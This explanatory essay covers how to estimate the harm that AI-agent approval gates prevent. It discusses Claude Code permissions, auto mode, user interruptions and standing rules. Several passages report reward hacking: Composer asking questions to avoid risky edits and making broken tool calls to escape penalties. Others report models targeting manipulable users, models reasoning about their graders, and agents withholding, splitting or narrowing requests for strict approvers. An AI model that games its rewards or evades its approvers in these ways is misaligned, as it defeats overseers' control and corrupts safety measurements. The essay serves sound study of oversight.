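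Retries cause an error in the opposite direction. In the customer-service experiment, agents made about 1.6 blocked calls per denied action after bare denials and 1.4 when they got a reason. Suppose A and B deny the same actions as before, but the log counts every failed retry. With bare denials, A would have 160 blocks and B 480, and the estimate would fall to 30/320, or 0.09. If both approvers gave reasons, it would be 30/280, or 0.11. Reasons would appear to make each denial more effective, even though they only reduced the number of repeated calls. Counting each denied action once brings the estimate back to 0.15.

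Using sessions also gives a more accurate margin of error, because requests in the same session share a user, a task and a history. This means 1,000 requests from 100 sessions contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. With ten requests per session and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the standard error would rise by about 38%, from roughly 0.04 to 0.05.

Session boundaries aren't always clear. Claude Code can give parts of a task to sub-agents that work in parallel with the main agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that each of these sub-agents keeps its own count of denials. The main agent may respond to one sub-agent's failure by giving the work to another, so the analyst should probably treat the main agent and all its sub-agents as one session.

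### When a session reaches the denial limit

Denial limits bring in another approver, and a strict reviewer reaches them much more often. If denials in the example are independent, the chance of three in a row within ten requests is about 0.7% under A and 15% under B. B blocks three times as often as A but reaches the limit about 20 times as often. Real reviewers block far fewer requests, so three denials in a row would almost never happen by chance. They are more likely when an agent keeps trying after a denial or when the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. Anthropic gives this lack of information as the usual cause of repeated blocks.

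Suppose the limit sends 40 of the 200 marginal requests from B to the user, who approves them all. Six of them (15%) are harmful, so B's total rises from 14 to 20. The estimate then depends on the choice of treatment, as it did when a senior engineer overruled refusals in the earlier example. It is 24/200, or 0.12, per denial by B and 24/160, or 0.15, per action that never ran.

A user whom Claude Code interrupts after a long automatic run might also do more than answer the prompt, such as looking through the agent's recent work and noticing other problems. If that prevented 4 more harms, B's total would be 16 and the two estimates would be 0.14 and 0.175. Neither estimate would equal the harm of the blocked action, and the user's extra attention would be a second channel that strict reviewers trigger more often.

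Dropping requests made after the limit would undo the random assignment, just as dropping edited requests does, because most of the dropped requests would be B's. The analysis should count each session under its randomly assigned reviewer, even if someone else makes the later decisions. Claude Code runs with nobody to ask are easier to interpret, because the agent continues without the blocked action and no second approver takes part.

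## People supervising Claude Code: approvals, interruptions and standing permissions

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user is the approver. After approving an action, the user can still watch the agent and stop it partway through. The user can also save a rule that lets similar actions run later without a prompt. A block rate doesn't measure either behavior. If users who approve a lot and users who refuse a lot differ in how closely they watch the agent, a leniency design attributes the effect of that difference to the refusals.

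### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without approval and also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

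Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to step in afterwards, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If lenient approvers generally behave like the experienced users, a leniency design will make blocked actions look safer than they are.

The study can't establish that, because experience was not randomly assigned. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people eventually changing a setting. The group that reaches 750 sessions also excludes everyone who stopped using the product earlier.

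Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anyone who compares loosely supervised agents with closely supervised ones is therefore partly comparing hard tasks with easy ones.

The two trends also come from separate plots against experience, so they don't show that the users who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt more. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

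The study also doesn't measure how much harm the interruptions prevented. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

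### Does watching replace careful review?

People who plan to watch the agent may pay less attention to its requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) list this as a hypothesis for future studies in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In their survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may be shifting their attention from approval to monitoring, but they didn't test whether the developers who watch are the same ones who approve without close review.

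A survey of developers tested a related question: whether those who give agents more freedom compensate by using more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access. It found no significant relationship in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less review, in 48 of 77 combinations. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show what causes what, and approving actions without close review isn't the same as rarely blocking them.

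In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Supervision seems to be partly a personal habit, so two approvers who receive the same mix of requests may supervise quite differently.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread of habits in interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on oversight, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, 52.3% checked the result afterwards and 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring. Respondents could give more than one answer.

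Their interviews also give a reason to expect the opposite of the pattern Anthropic describes. Risk, trust in the agent and time pressure affected both how carefully people read requests and how closely they watched afterwards. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result at the end. If some approvers are busier, they will approve more and watch less. Strict approvers would then also watch more closely, and the estimate would be too high.

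Both patterns could hold at once. A risky task may make an approver more careful at every stage, but random assignment spreads risky tasks evenly across approvers, so this doesn't bias the comparison. Any bias depends on whether approvers with low block rates watch more or less than those with high block rates, and none of these studies measured that.

### Closer watching in the worked example

In the worked example, approver A blocks 100 of 1,000 requests and ends with 44 harms, while approver B blocks 300 and ends with 14. Suppose A watches the agent after approving its actions, as a court does when it releases a defendant under supervision, and thereby stops a quarter of the harm. A's total falls to 33 and the estimate becomes

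(33 − 14)/200 = 19/200 = 0.095

If B watches instead and is equally good at it, B's total falls from 14 to 10.5 and the estimate becomes 33.5/200, or about 0.17.

| Who stops a quarter of the harm by watching | Harms under A | Harms under B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 14 | 0.15 |
| A only | 33 | 14 | 0.095 |
| B only | 44 | 10.5 | 0.17 |
| Both | 33 | 10.5 | 0.11 |

The same skill at watching has a much larger effect when the lenient approver has it. If w(A) and w(B) are the shares of harm that each approver stops by watching, then

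estimate = 0.15 − 0.22 × w(A) + 0.07 × w(B)

Each approver's multiplier is the number of harms it lets through per 1,000 requests, divided by the 200 additional refusals. A lets through about three times as much harm as B, so A has three times as much to catch. The two effects would cancel only if B caught about three times as large a share as A.

When both approvers watch equally well, the exclusion restriction holds, because an approved action has the same consequences whoever approved it. The estimate of 0.11 is then the correct effect of blocking when somebody watches the approved actions. It understates the harm the blocked actions would have done with nobody watching, which is 0.15, because watching would have stopped a quarter of the harm from the marginal requests. A company that used the 0.11 to justify loosening its gate would need to keep watching the approved actions.

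Anthropic's interruption rates give a rough sense of scale. If A interrupts 9% of approved actions and B 5%, both at random and always in time to prevent any harm, A's harms fall to about 40 and B's to 13.3, so the estimate is 0.13. The estimate will be lower if approvers can tell which actions are dangerous, and closer to 0.15 if they usually react after the damage is done.

There are too many interruptions for their count to put a useful limit on the error. A approves 900 requests, and 9% of those is 81 interruptions, nearly twice the number of harms there were to prevent. As with edits, it is more useful to check what each interruption stopped. If only 10 of the 81 stopped an action that could have done damage, and each prevented at most one harm, the estimate is too low by at most 10/200, or 0.05. This check requires a log of what the agent was doing when the user stopped it, but only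 20% of respondents in the developer survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

### How one approval can remove later actions from review

A standing permission is a saved rule that lets later actions of the same kind run without review. For example, when Claude Code prompts for approval to run a project's tests, the user can approve that one command or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the second choice saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Approving several commands chained together can save up to five rules. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

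Approving a plan can have a similar effect. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes changes before making them. Anthropic's documentation lists an option that approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode, after which the user sees far fewer of the actions that carry out the plan.

Standing permissions are common. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reported that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can run arbitrary code and so allow nearly as much. In addition, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

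Someone may save one of these rules because the prompts are annoying, without having judged that the action is safe. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a preference, and a third of the practitioners they surveyed said they had become less careful about requests over time.

Saved rules can distort the estimate even when they change nothing about harm. Suppose A's rules let 300 of A's 1,000 actions run without review. A would have approved all of them anyway, and 4 of them do harm. A still has 44 harms and 100 blocks in total, but a log of reviewed requests contains only 700 requests, 100 blocks and 40 harms. A's block rate appears to be 14.3% instead of 10%, and A's harm rate 5.7% instead of 4.4%. The estimate becomes

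(0.057 − 0.014)/(0.300 − 0.143) = 0.27

That estimate is nearly twice the correct figure only because A's routine actions are missing from the data. Counting every action, reviewed or not, brings it back to 0.15.

Rules can also let through actions that A would have refused if asked. Suppose they cover 20 of the 100 actions that both approvers normally block, and 5 of those 20 do harm. A then has 49 harms and 80 blocks. The estimate is (49 − 14)/(300 − 80), or 0.16, which is correct for the 220 actions that ran under A but not under B. An analyst who used A's block rate from before the rules would divide by 200 and get 0.175.

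If A and B take turns supervising an agent in the same repository, A's permission rules may also apply in B's sessions. Suppose those rules let through 50 of the 200 marginal actions that B would have refused, and the usual 15% of the 50 are harmful. The estimate remains 0.15 because the difference in harm and the gap in blocks both shrink by a quarter. But the smaller gap increases the bias from any other way the approvers affect harm, such as watching the agent or giving reasons, by a third, because each harm prevented that way is now divided by 150 instead of 200.

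*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that shows how standing rules change the mix of requests people see. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. Some approved actions one at a time, some worked with an automated reviewer, and some first wrote four standing rules. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time (confidence interval 10 to 40). Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

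The rules were only part of the problem. Salerno and colleagues report that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them as a prompt. Across the full sample, people who had written rules then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who approved actions one at a time. Writing rules may have made people less careful at the prompt, but the two groups weren't judging the same set of actions, because rule writers were prompted only about the actions their rules had sent back. Block rates calculated from prompts alone would be hard to compare for the same reason, even with participants assigned at random.

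### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic's August 2026 post compares human approval with auto mode twice. For the first comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

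| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. This is strong evidence that auto mode's classifier is better at recognising them than people clicking through prompts. Both judged every command, so the trial also shows how their decisions overlap, which an ordinary log can't. Auto mode blocked nearly everything the testers refused, which is close to what monotonicity requires.

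The trial measured only testers' decisions. It changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran whatever the tester chose. Testers couldn't notice damage and step in, and the agent couldn't try something else after a refusal. The result therefore can't show how much harm auto mode would prevent in real work.

The testers' catch rate may also be lower than that of people working on their own projects. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, like the testers'. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%.

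People's attention also declined over a session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A person's block rate therefore depends partly on how many prompts they have already answered. Standing permissions reduce that number, so a user who saves rules for routine commands might pay more attention to the prompts that remain. Nobody has measured whether this extra attention makes up for the actions the rules let through.

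The close overlap between testers and auto mode applies only to dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that people refuse 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, down from 7% based on its March 2026 figure of 93% approved. Users probably refuse many harmless actions that they just don't want. The classifier would allow most of these, since it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

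This could make a leniency design fail badly if the analyst treated people and auto mode as two approvers. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. At the rates above, people would refuse 30 requests, including about 1 of the dangerous ones. Auto mode would refuse about 13, including 9 of the dangerous ones. By block rate, people are the stricter approver, yet they let through 9 harms to auto mode's 1. The estimate would be

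(1 − 9)/(30 − 13) = −0.47

The two approvers refuse different requests, which violates monotonicity. This is why each additional refusal appears to cause about half a harm.

Comparing individual users with one another would avoid the worst of this. But their block rates average 3% and probably differ by only a few points, so small differences in how closely they watch could still cause a large error. A block rate based on permission prompts also leaves out much of the control users exert, including their rejection of 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

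### Harm in flagged sessions

The second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

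Unlike the tester trial, this comparison measures harm in real work, so it reflects any harm people prevented by watching and anything agents did after a refusal. It is evidence that, among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval than with auto mode. It can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their mode. Those who switched to auto mode may have had safer tasks, better backups or more experience. Or they may have used it for riskier work, in which case the comparison understates its benefit.

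Looking only at flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes appear different. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic gives no flagging rates for the two modes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

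Even randomly assigning the mode wouldn't isolate the effect of blocking, because the modes differ in several other ways. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. It also checks the work of sub-agents before they start and after they finish, and scans tool results for hostile instructions. When a user refuses an action in manual mode without adding a comment, Claude stops and waits, but after a denial in auto mode it continues by another route.

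Standing permissions also differ between the two modes. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run anything in Python, and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules stay in force. A user with a broad rule therefore has many more unreviewed actions in manual mode than in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions appeared in a prompt and how many ran under a saved rule. If most ran under rules, the 6.3% reflects the rules people save more than the decisions they make when asked.

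On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while leaving it optional for Enterprise customers. Comparing how harm changed on the two kinds of plan would reduce the bias from users choosing auto mode themselves, although people who had already picked a default could keep it. The comparison would estimate the effect of the whole mode, including its scanning, suspended rules and fewer questions. That is the right estimate for choosing a default, but dividing it by the difference in block rates wouldn't show how much harm blocking an action prevents.

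## Agents that learn from approvers and change what they ask for

A refusal or a comment can change what an agent does for the rest of a session. The effect can last much longer if a developer trains the agent on people's responses, or if the agent keeps notes about the people it works with. These responses can also change which actions the agent proposes. An agent that has learned what a strict approver refuses may stop submitting those requests, so the log shows neither the requests nor the refusals.

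### How Composer learns from its users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor was training its Composer model as of March 2026. Cursor gives users the current version, records how they respond, and turns those responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Cursor runs the new version through coding tests to check whether anything has got worse, and releases it if the results are good. One cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions and takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

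Live training refines a model that has learned most of its skills elsewhere. Composer 2 practised on simulated coding sessions, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Federico Cassano, who led the research on it, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so a model has to be good before it can learn from users. He says the live training uses signs that a user was happy or sad about a response, but he gives no further details, so it's unclear whether refusing a command at a permission prompt lowers the reward.

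Cursor compared the live-trained version of Composer 1.5 with the old version in an A/B test. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The first result doesn't prove that the edits got better, because a larger share of edits would also stay if the model avoided difficult ones, as Composer learned to do at one point.

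### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit lowered the reward, but a clarifying question was not penalized because it contained no code. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the decline, and changed the reward function to stabilize it.

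Composer had exploited a similar gap. Cursor originally discarded training examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. An analyst who deletes malformed requests from a gate's log could lose evidence of the same behavior.

Another Cursor model, Tab, learns to withhold suggestions by design. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

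0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and almost all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions. If users had accepted 30% before, the rejection rate would have fallen from 70% to about 62%, even if users were no more lenient.

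The same reasoning applies to an approval gate, though the threshold depends on the rewards and penalties. If the penalty for a refused request is nine times the reward for an approved one, the agent does best by submitting only requests with at least a 90% chance of approval. Fewer requests meet that threshold when the approver is strict. This can bias a comparison of approvers, depending on whether the agent learns one standard for all of them or a different one for each.

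### Learning that all approvers share

Composer's live training pools many users' responses and gives all of them the same new version. In the worked example, approver A blocks 100 of 1,000 requests and ends with 44 harms, while approver B blocks 300 and ends with 14. Of the 200 marginal requests, 15% are harmful. The examples here follow 1,000 occasions per approver on which the original agent would have submitted a request, so that the counts stay comparable once the agent starts withholding requests.

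Suppose pooled training teaches the agent to withhold 100 of the marginal requests from everybody. Fifteen of them would have done harm under A, so A's total falls to 29. B would have blocked all 100, so B's blocks fall to 200 and B's harms stay at 14. The estimate is

(29 − 14)/(200 − 100) = 0.15

This is correct for the marginal requests that the new version still submits. The comparison works because A and B supervise the same agent.

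Mixing versions of the agent can bias the estimate. Suppose that 80% of A's occasions involve the old version and 80% of B's involve the new one. A then averages 41 harms and 100 blocks, and B averages 14 harms and 220 blocks. The estimate is 27/120, or about 0.23, but the correct value is 0.15 for both versions. Comparing A and B within each version removes the error.

When versions last five hours, however, each one provides little data. If each approver handles 40 requests per version, the standard error of a single version's estimate is about 0.2. Averaging 25 versions reduces it to 0.04 but takes five days, so the result mostly describes agents that are no longer in use. Cassano expects the interval between versions to lengthen as agents take on longer tasks, which would make estimation easier.

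A comparison within one version of the agent also leaves out the approvers' influence on the next version. If a company replaced all its lenient approvers with strict ones, the agent would receive more refusals in training and might propose different actions. One company's approvers probably have little influence on a model trained on all of Cursor's users, but they could have much more on a model trained only on that company's logs. Their influence can last beyond live training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that this later model learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents.

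### Learning tied to one approver

An agent may also keep notes about each user or follow instructions that the user has saved. If its notes on B include "don't propose deleting logs", it will stop submitting log deletions to B while still submitting them to A. This violates the exclusion restriction, because being assigned to B prevents harm without B refusing anything.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations. Such tailoring would bias comparisons between approvers at different companies. Two approvers at the same company would share one tuned model, so comparing them could avoid this bias.

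Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, measured how much an agent can learn from one person. Thirty people each worked with an agent on 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. They could message the agent, edit its files, change its plan and correct its grading criteria. For one comparison, Wang and colleagues took the sessions of the ten people whose agents had not adapted and had a model turn each person's actions into notes and procedures for later tasks, once using only the messages and once using everything the person had done. The table gives the share of each person's criteria that the agent's first attempt met.

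| What the agent learned from | Writing | Data visualization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8% | 66.4% |
| Messages only | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| All human actions | 84.9% | 75.6% |

Messages alone produced about a quarter of the full improvement in writing and a sixth in data visualization. An analyst who recorded only approvers' written comments could miss most of what agents learned from them. The experiment measured the quality of finished work, not harm, and nobody in it decided whether to allow a risky action. But it showed that a person's edits can noticeably change an agent's first attempts within 20 tasks.

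Wang and colleagues also changed the model's weights by training it to prefer work revised after a person's corrections over its own first attempt. The improvements were similar or larger. Deleting an agent's notes between approvers would undo the adaptation stored in those notes, but not the changes to its weights.

Some of what an agent learns from one person also applies to other people. About 70% of the criteria were shared by most other participants. Adapted agents improved by 0.3% to 8.8% on the shared criteria and by 6.2% to 19.6% on the personal ones. Only what an agent learns from one approver and not the other will bias a comparison between them.

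Behavior can also differ by user without a separate copy of the model for each. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains a single model on user conversations, with rewards that depend on a description of each user's preferences. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) trains small add-ons for different types of user and picks among them based on the request or the conversation so far. A much simpler mechanism, such as a filter on suggestions, may be enough. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, hid suggestions that scored below 15% on a filter. One of the filter's 11 inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score estimated the chance of acceptance, as Cursor guesses, users who often rejected suggestions would probably have seen fewer of them.

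### Models that respond to who is evaluating them

A model trained on feedback from all approvers together may still learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. An average would hide this behavior, because if the harm rate rose from 4.4% to 20% for 2% of users and stayed at 4.4% for the others, the overall rate would rise only to 4.7%.

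In a more recent experiment, Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was, which a label in the prompt stated. After training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers when the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. Models trained without labels or with shuffled ones accepted about 48%.

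The correctly trained model made more errors as the labels described more permissive evaluators, while the other models' error rates stayed high whatever the label. Only six of nine training runs produced this effect, so it was not reliable. Harris and colleagues also trained the model to respond to the label, whereas an agent at an approval gate would usually have to work out how strict its approver is from earlier decisions.

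An agent may be able to learn an approver's preferences from records of past sessions. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a test of personalized web agents, a language model read such records and recovered on average 51.67% of the preferences in each simulated user's profile. Wiping an agent's saved notes may therefore not stop it from using an approver's preferences if it can still read old sessions.

Large commercial models also reason about evaluation without being deliberately trained to do so. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that the company's o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen during training meant to improve capabilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, warns that a model can learn to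 aim at its grader's judgments instead of what its designers intended. Cassano gives the example of Composer, which sometimes recognizes that it's in a simulated environment and tries tricks to get a better reward.

None of this work compares how an agent behaves with strict and lenient approvers at a gate. But it suggests the behavior could differ, even when everyone uses the same version of the agent, so the difference is worth checking for.

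### Why withheld requests act as unrecorded blocks

Suppose now that the agent learns from B alone and stops submitting 100 of the marginal requests that B would block. It behaves as before with A. B's recorded blocks fall from 300 to 200, but the harms stay at 44 and 14, because the withheld actions don't run under B either way. The estimate becomes

(44 − 14)/(200 − 100) = 30/100 = 0.30

The estimate has doubled, although the blocked actions are no more dangerous than before. B's strictness still prevents 200 actions that would have run under A, and those 200 would have caused 30 harms. The log records only 100 of them as blocks, so the estimate divides the 30 harms by 100 instead of 200. In the general formula, withholding is a second channel that prevents 15 harms per 1,000 occasions under B, which adds 0.015/0.10 = 0.15 to the estimate.

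An analyst who divides by submitted requests gets a different wrong answer. B now has 900 requests, with 14 harms and 200 blocks, so its harm rate is 1.6% and its block rate is 22.2%. A's rates are 4.4% and 10%. Dividing the difference in harm rates by the difference in block rates gives about 0.23.

The error grows quickly as the agent learns. If it withholds a share u of the marginal requests from B, then

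estimate = 0.15/(1 − u)

When u is 25%, the estimate is 0.20, and when u is 75%, it is 0.60. The slope check that Frandsen and colleagues designed for judges could detect the problem only when u exceeds 85%, where the estimate exceeds one harm per block.

Withholding requests can make the stricter approver look more lenient. If the agent stops submitting to B all 200 marginal requests and 50 of the 100 that both approvers would block, B records only 50 blocks. A records 100 and so appears stricter, yet A has 44 harms and B has 14. The estimate is (14 − 44)/(100 − 50) = −0.60, which would mean that each block caused 0.6 harms on average.

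The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the agent has worked with A for longer and has learned not to submit 50 of the 100 requests that both approvers would block, while still submitting them to B. A's blocks fall to 50, and the estimate is 30/250, or 0.12. This could happen if lenient approvers are often experienced users, as Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest. They may block few requests partly because their agents have learned not to submit the ones they would block.

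### Split and narrowed requests

Instead of withholding a request, an agent may submit it in another form or ask a question, as Composer did. The table shows what happens if the agent treats 100 of the marginal requests differently when B is the approver. In every case, A has 100 blocks and 44 harms.

| What happens to the 100 requests under B | B's recorded blocks | Harms under B | Estimate from blocks | Estimate from actions the agent ran |
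|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted as before, and B refuses them | 300 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Withheld | 200 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Replaced by questions, and B does 40 of the actions by hand | 200 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Each split into three, and B refuses every part | 500 | 14 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Narrowed, and B approves them | 200 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, B's own work is as risky as the agent's, so 6 of the 40 actions do harm. The correct calculation divides 24 harms by the 160 actions that nobody carried out and again gives 0.15, but it requires a record of what B did by hand.

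Splitting makes each refusal look less useful because one dangerous action now counts as three blocks. But refusals look more useful than they are if B refuses only one part of each split request and approves the other two, which are harmless. B then has 300 blocks among 1,200 requests, so the block rate falls from 30% to 25% and the harm rate from 1.4% to 1.2%. Dividing the difference in harm rates by the difference in block rates gives about 0.22, while counting each original action once gives the correct 0.15. If the agent splits an action so finely that B approves every part, the action runs and should count as an approval.

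Narrowing a request changes which action runs, just as narrowing a patent claim changes what the patent covers. In the table, the narrowed requests do harm 5% of the time instead of 15%, so narrowing prevents 10 harms. B's 100 extra refusals prevent another 15, but the estimate attributes all 25 to the refusals. Unlike an approver's edit, the agent's narrowing leaves no original command to log, because the agent never submitted it.

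Agents may also switch tools. According to the Composer 2 report, the model sometimes started using only the terminal during training. If a gate reviewed terminal commands but not edits made with the editing tool, this switch would increase the number of requests for the same work. If the agent switched only for some approvers, those approvers would also review a different mix of actions.

### Checking what the agent did not submit

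Random assignment can reveal withheld requests. If A and B receive similar tasks, their agents should submit similar numbers of requests. In the example, A receives 1,000 and B 900. If requests arrive randomly and independently, the difference has a standard error of about 44, so a shortfall of 100 would be unusual. Requests from the same session tend to cluster, so analysts would need a larger log to detect a similar shortfall in practice. They also need to compare requests per task, because a log that starts with the request doesn't show when one is missing.

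The last column of the table uses the tasks differently, dividing the difference in harm by the difference in the number of actions the agent ran, which was 900 under A and usually 700 under B. This corrects for withheld requests, and for split ones when B refuses every part. It fails when B approves two parts of each split request, because the agent then also runs 900 actions under B and the difference is zero. The estimate is also wrong if the agent replaces withheld actions with other ones. If it replaced 60 of them with harmless actions, it would run 760 actions under B, and the estimate would be 30/140, or 0.21.

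Counts of requests and actions also don't reveal narrowing, because a narrowed request still counts as one. To find it, an analyst has to compare the commands themselves, for example by checking whether deletions submitted to B cover fewer files than those submitted to A for the same kinds of task.

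## What the cases share, and how a study of approvers could be designed

In each case, the person or model making a decision also affects outcomes in another way. The table compares these other effects. For approvers of AI agents, "too high" and "too low" describe the estimate of harm prevented per block.

| Case and second channel | Differs by approver, or follows any block? | Direction of the error | Has anyone measured the error? | What would reveal it |
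|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability examiners: appeals lengthen the wait | Follows any denial | Effect of an award looks too small | Yes | Waiting times plotted against strictness |
| Criminal court judges: other decisions about the same person | Differs by judge | Either | Yes, in Ohio | Records of the other decisions |
| Patent examiners: narrower claims | Differs by examiner | Unknown | No | Claims before and after examination |
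| Approvers who edit commands | Differs by approver | Too high if strict approvers edit more, too low if lenient ones do | No | Original and edited commands |
| Reasons given with a denial | Follows any denial, but some reasons are more useful | Too high if the strict approver's reasons help more | No | The same denials with a fixed message |
| Watching after approval | Differs by approver | Too low if lenient approvers watch more | No | A log of what each interruption stopped |
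| Standing permissions | Differs by approver | Too high if the log omits a lenient approver's unreviewed actions | No | A log of every action, reviewed or not |
| Agents that learn what to request | Follows any block if the agent treats all approvers alike, otherwise differs | Too high if the agent withholds requests from the strict approver | No | Requests per task |

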